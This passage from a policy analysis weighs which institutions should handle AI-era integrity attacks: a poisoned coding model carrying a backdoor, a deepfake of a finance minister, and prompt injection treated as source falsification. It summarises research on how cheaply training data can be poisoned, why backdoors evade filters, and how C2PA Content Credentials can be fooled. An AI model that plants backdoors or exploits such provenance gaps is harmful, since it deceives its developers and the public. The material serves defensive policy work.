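| Pravda network, France | VIGINUM | Yes | No | Yes |
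| TikTok campaign, Romania | Central Electoral Bureau | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interference in Moldova's 2025 election | Several agencies together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitation local newspapers, US | FBI | No | Partly | No |

The failures have different causes, so no single reform would fix them all. France lacks power over the platforms, Romania's election officials lacked information, and American officials gave up the duty to look for imitation newspapers. Commercial AI does worst because all three tests fail when someone with no foreign sponsor poisons an American model. The NSA does well in a similar case because the government owns the network. This suggests asking first who controls what the attacker changed.

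### What did the attacker alter?

Engineers detect an alteration by comparing the current version with a trusted one, and they repair it by restoring the trusted version. The first duty should therefore fall on whoever holds the trusted version and can change the damaged one.

The organisation that keeps a set of records should nearly always be responsible for dealing with their manipulation. If an intruder changes the blood types in a hospital's records, the hospital has backups and access logs, and it can test its patients again. The organisation should also be responsible for Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, which limit who may change a record and how. There are few legal obstacles to correcting records, because nobody has a right to a false entry in somebody else's database. A cyber agency can help, but it normally needs consent or a warrant to enter a private network.

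A model is harder because its developer may have no trusted version, since the training run may have produced only the poisoned weights. The developer still has a great advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the weights or the training data. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators who can only question a model are unlikely to find a backdoor, while those who can study its weights often find what questioning misses.

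Searching the training data is a poor substitute for a trusted version. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to publish 250,000, only about 0.0003 per cent of the text. If the filter also wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

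Only the developer can repair the model. If further training does not remove the backdoor, the developer may have to restart the whole training run, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic. Customers can limit the damage by buying from several developers and using the models to check one another's work, which is Rona's old advice to the Pentagon. Speech law hardly matters in this case, but competition law does, because rival developers may fear that regulators will treat sharing information about attacks as collusion.

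A forged video of a finance minister announcing a bank closure falsifies the source of a message. The minister knows what the minister said, and the platform knows which accounts posted the video. The law limits government action more tightly here because parody and anonymity are lawful, although a government can act against an impostor. Prompt injection also fits this category because the AI assistant treats text from a stranger as if it came from its user. The company that runs the assistant should have to track where each piece of text came from and restrict what the assistant may do after reading it.

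Nobody holds a trusted copy of what an audience believes about events. Lin told Inside Cybersecurity that "there's no downloadable patch for the human mind". Influence campaigns are also hard to notice. Lin wrote in Lawfare that a country usually knows when somebody has attacked it with conventional weapons, but must first discover that an influence campaign exists. Platforms, researchers and agencies such as VIGINUM can find coordinated accounts, but journalists, political opponents and voters have to do the correcting. In the United States, courts uphold limits on the content of speech only if the government has a compelling interest and has tailored the limit narrowly to it.

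Many attacks belong in two categories. The deepfake of the minister, for example, misrepresents who made an announcement and changes what the public believes about its banks. Officials can, and should, determine whether the minister made the announcement without ruling on whether the banks are sound.

### Content Credentials as a check on sources

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about a piece of content's history, and presents adoption as voluntary. The signed history, known as Content Credentials, works in four steps:

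1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about how it made or changed the file.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the protected parts of the file, and signs the manifest and hash with a secret key.
3. A certificate identifies the company or device that holds the key.
4. A program called a validator later recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

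As with signed model weights, a match shows that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since it was signed, but not that the content was truthful to begin with. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, that validated provenance does not prove that content is true. Viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer.

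Credentials would help the finance ministry if it signed every official video. An editor who received an unsigned announcement of a bank closure would then have a reason to call the ministry before broadcasting it. But most genuine videos carry no credentials, so a missing credential is little help in judging whether a clip filmed by a passer-by is real.

The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concluded that it fails to achieve either of the two security goals it claims. One of the team works at the NSA. Their examples include:

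- A photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's validator still called the signature valid and another validator called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, because the standard makes that check optional.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
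- Anyone can replace the timestamp on a signed file without breaking the signature.
- An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Clark and Wilson's model depended on people examining the programs that handle protected data. C2PA certifies products largely on their makers' own reports, and nobody inspects the code. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the idea promising and say the Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 update adopted some of their suggestions. But they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

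Young and colleagues worry more about people misreading the signals. They describe a "reversal attack", which makes genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For instance, a government that wanted to discredit a real photograph of a massacre might retouch one corner with an AI tool so that a platform labelled the whole picture as AI-made. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of an image was edited, and pairing credentials with an invisible watermark so that a validator can recover a manifest that someone has removed.

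Platforms often remove credentials attached to AI-generated content. In a *Washington Post* test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reporters posted one AI-generated video with credentials on eight platforms, and none kept the data. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test of more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. That was an improvement on October 2025, when Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. These were easy cases because the material came from well-known companies that had promised to cooperate, whereas a hostile service would choose a tool that adds no mark.

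Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rule should make ordinary AI images easier to recognise, which helps mainly by leaving investigators with fewer files of unknown origin.

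### A wider remit for the cyber agency

The cheapest reform is to extend an existing agency's duties, and cyber agencies have begun to move in this direction. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents in AI systems, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on Content Credentials. The World Economic Forum argues that disinformation researchers could catalogue attackers' methods, as cyber defenders do, to anticipate their next move.

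If a stranger planted a backdoor in an American developer's coding model by posting text in public repositories, a cyber agency with a wider remit would be well suited to handle it. The agency employs engineers, handles confidential reports and could warn other developers that had collected the same pages. It would need a law requiring developers to report any backdoor that survived into a finished model.

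Suppose a foreign service spreads the deepfake of the finance minister through 2,000 fake accounts. The cyber agency could establish whether anyone had hacked the ministry and help it sign its videos. To go further, the agency would have to monitor what people were saying about the banks.

A cyber agency's remit should cover models and the systems that authenticate sources, and the law should limit it to those. CISA's history is the best argument against a broader remit. The agency expanded its work from wrong election dates to "malinformation", and in the backlash that followed, election offices also lost some technical protection that hardly anyone had objected to.

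### A separate agency against manipulation

A service like VIGINUM is much better suited to handling the deepfake. Its analysts could show that the 2,000 accounts acted together, look for a foreign link and publish the evidence, while the cyber agency stayed out of politics. They might still be too slow, because a false report of a bank closure can start a run in an afternoon and attribution may take weeks. The service would have to announce early that the accounts were behaving suspiciously and name the culprit later, if at all.

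The same agency would not help against the backdoor, which falls outside criteria like France's. Those criteria address much of the fear that such an agency would become a political censor, but they exclude domestic deception. The agency would also depend on support from successive governments. American offices lost that support in 2025, and a statute alone would not protect Britain's planned centre from the same pressure.

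### A central coordinator

Lin's 2019 article, *On the Organization of the U.S. Government*, appeared two years before the congressional testimony. Lin's book chapter of the same title describes a government of 15 departments and many independent agencies, each with its own legal authorities and the expertise to use them. Influence operations cut across all of these. Inside Cybersecurity summarised Lin's view of how well this structure suits the problem as "Not very well."

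Dividing the work this way might require someone to be in charge of it all. The Strategy Bridge's *The United States National Security Council Needs an Information Warfare Directorate* (2019) argued that Washington had left the problem largely to the Departments of Defense and State, which Congress had told to plan against Russian information warfare. Those departments work mainly abroad, but the audience under attack was in the United States. For AI threats, Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argued for a "fusion center", an office that pools information from several agencies.

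The EU has set up a coordinating body. In 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a structure that would strengthen detection and the ability to act and impose sanctions. The centre that opened in February 2026, as part of the European Democracy Shield programme, is milder. The European Commission's *The new European Centre for Democratic Resilience starts its work* (2026) describes it as a voluntary hub that respects national powers. All 27 member states take part. According to the Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, their contact points had met eight times by 18 November, and the centre had held two training sessions. Civil society organisations could apply to join a separate platform until January 2027.

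*European Democracy Shield*, Bressanelli's (2025) briefing for the European Parliament, compares the centre with four networks whose work partly overlaps with its own. One lets governments exchange alerts about foreign manipulation, one links election authorities, one brings together organisations that analyse foreign campaigns, and one supports research and fact-checking. The Commission, which had warned against duplication, now says the centre will connect the networks, which use different methods and have weak links to the authorities that can act. That is a reasonable aim, but a network of networks can easily hold many meetings and decide little. The Brussels Times' *Fight for democratic resilience* warned of a "talk-shop trap" in the week the centre opened.

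A coordinator is most useful for moving information between bodies that already have duties and powers. In Romania, a coordinator required to pass the intelligence service's findings to the electoral bureau within a day could have made a difference. A coordinator would help in the same way with the minister's deepfake if there were bodies responsible for dealing with it.

In the case of the poisoned model, an American coordinator could only convene advisers, none of whom could compel the developer to act. The EU centre would not take the case, because it deals with foreign manipulation and disinformation. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, make a similar point about the White House's plans for an AI chief, writing that "a new title or organization will accomplish little" without authority and accountability.

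### Responsibility on AI developers

Developers are the obvious people to deal with a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to help developers with exercises, standards, shared warnings and research, and most of what they propose would be voluntary at first.

Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies while private specialists try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and a few more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. The exercises have a precedent from 1997, when an NSA team using only publicly available tools simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team's success eventually led to the creation of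 Cyber Command.

They admit they do not know how to rehearse the poisoning of public pre-training data. Later training might remove the poison, but if it did not, the company might have to restart training. The exercises would therefore prepare developers much better for disloyal employees and stolen passwords than for a stranger posting poisoned text online.

The proposed standards have a similar bias. Banerjee and Aarne would define three levels of protection by the attacker's resources, from about ten people with $1 million to 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion. That is a sensible way to plan against break-ins, but someone can post 250 poisoned documents with hardly any money or staff. A developer could therefore meet the highest level for its network and still train on those documents.

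Banerjee and Aarne's most useful idea for this case is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Several other industries already have one. Banerjee and Aarne want the AI version to cover poisoning as well as hacking, and to explicitly protect developers from competition law when they discuss it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC, but for infrastructure companies that use AI rather than for AI developers.

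Progress since then has been slow and scattered:

- In February 2026 a senior CISA official described the AI-ISAC as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).
- In July CISA set up a body called ANCHOR-CI for sharing information with infrastructure companies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that its charter drops the liability protection that its predecessor offered.
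- The same month the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports.
- In August an industry alliance that includes Nvidia proposed its own Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).
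- In November the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that the 2015 law on sharing cyber information was close to expiring.

A developer that found a backdoor could report it through several channels, but none was clearly built for poisoned models. "AI-powered attacks" are attacks that use AI, and the group announced in July deals with vulnerabilities. The lack of legal protection matters more than the number of channels, because a company's lawyers will advise silence if disclosure could lead to a lawsuit.

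Voluntary schemes also depend on companies reporting defects in their own products. Cilluffo and Sellers would therefore make the duties compulsory. They want independent evaluators inside the laboratories with access to the training process, rapid reports of serious incidents, and a rule that companies preserve the evidence. Their plan suits the case of a poisoned model well, although evaluators who depend on a company for daily access may grow too close to that company.

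Developers can do less about the deepfake. They can mark what their tools produce and close the accounts of people who misuse them, but the foreign service may be running an openly available model on its own computers. Few people would want an AI company to decide what the public should believe about the country's banks.

### Civil society and platforms

Democracies could leave that last decision to journalists, researchers, campaigners and the platforms where people argue, as they usually have. This is close to the default in the United States, according to Lin's account of American law. It also avoids giving a future government a tool for suppressing its critics.

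Outsiders have a good record of finding problems, from the EchoLeak vulnerability to chatbots that repeat Russian propaganda. An independent researcher might well find the backdoor in the poisoned model before its developer did, but could not repair it. That would still require a developer willing to listen and an agency that could make the developer act.

In the deepfake case, the platform can do most of the immediate work. It has login records that no ministry or newspaper can see, and it can remove 2,000 false accounts in minutes. But it may have little incentive to act quickly, since a dramatic video brings in viewers. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found visible labels on only 16.5 per cent of the AI-made misinformation it identified, which had drawn about 34 million views. Outsiders cannot force platforms to improve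 without a law. The public cannot always check for itself whether content is AI-made, either. In August 2026 Indicator could find tools for detecting AI content from only six of 13 companies, and it fooled all but one of the tools.

Government money and meetings, even when meant to help, can also make civil society groups look like agents of the state. The EU centre promises to respect the independence of the groups on its platform, but Storm-1516 would readily portray them as paid censors. The groups would do better to publish their methods and funding, as they already ask the platforms to do.

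### The two cases under a combined arrangement

The proposals each handle part of the problem and can work together. Once the developer found the backdoor, the law would require it to preserve the training data and tell the cyber agency within days. The agency would pass the suspect pages to other developers and warn government customers, who could switch to another supplier's model. The developer would pay for the retraining. If the text appeared to come from a foreign service, the FBI would investigate it as sabotage.

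The finance ministry would answer the deepfake with a signed denial, and the platform would remove the accounts impersonating people. The counter-manipulation agency would publish what it knew about the network, and a coordinator would make sure the central bank was told within the hour. Nobody would act against posts by citizens who sincerely thought the banks were in trouble, even if they got the idea from the forged video.

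This arrangement is weakest when the forger is a citizen, because a French-style agency would have to drop the case. Election or fraud law might then apply, or the minister might sue, but the public would rely on the platform and the press to explain who made the video.
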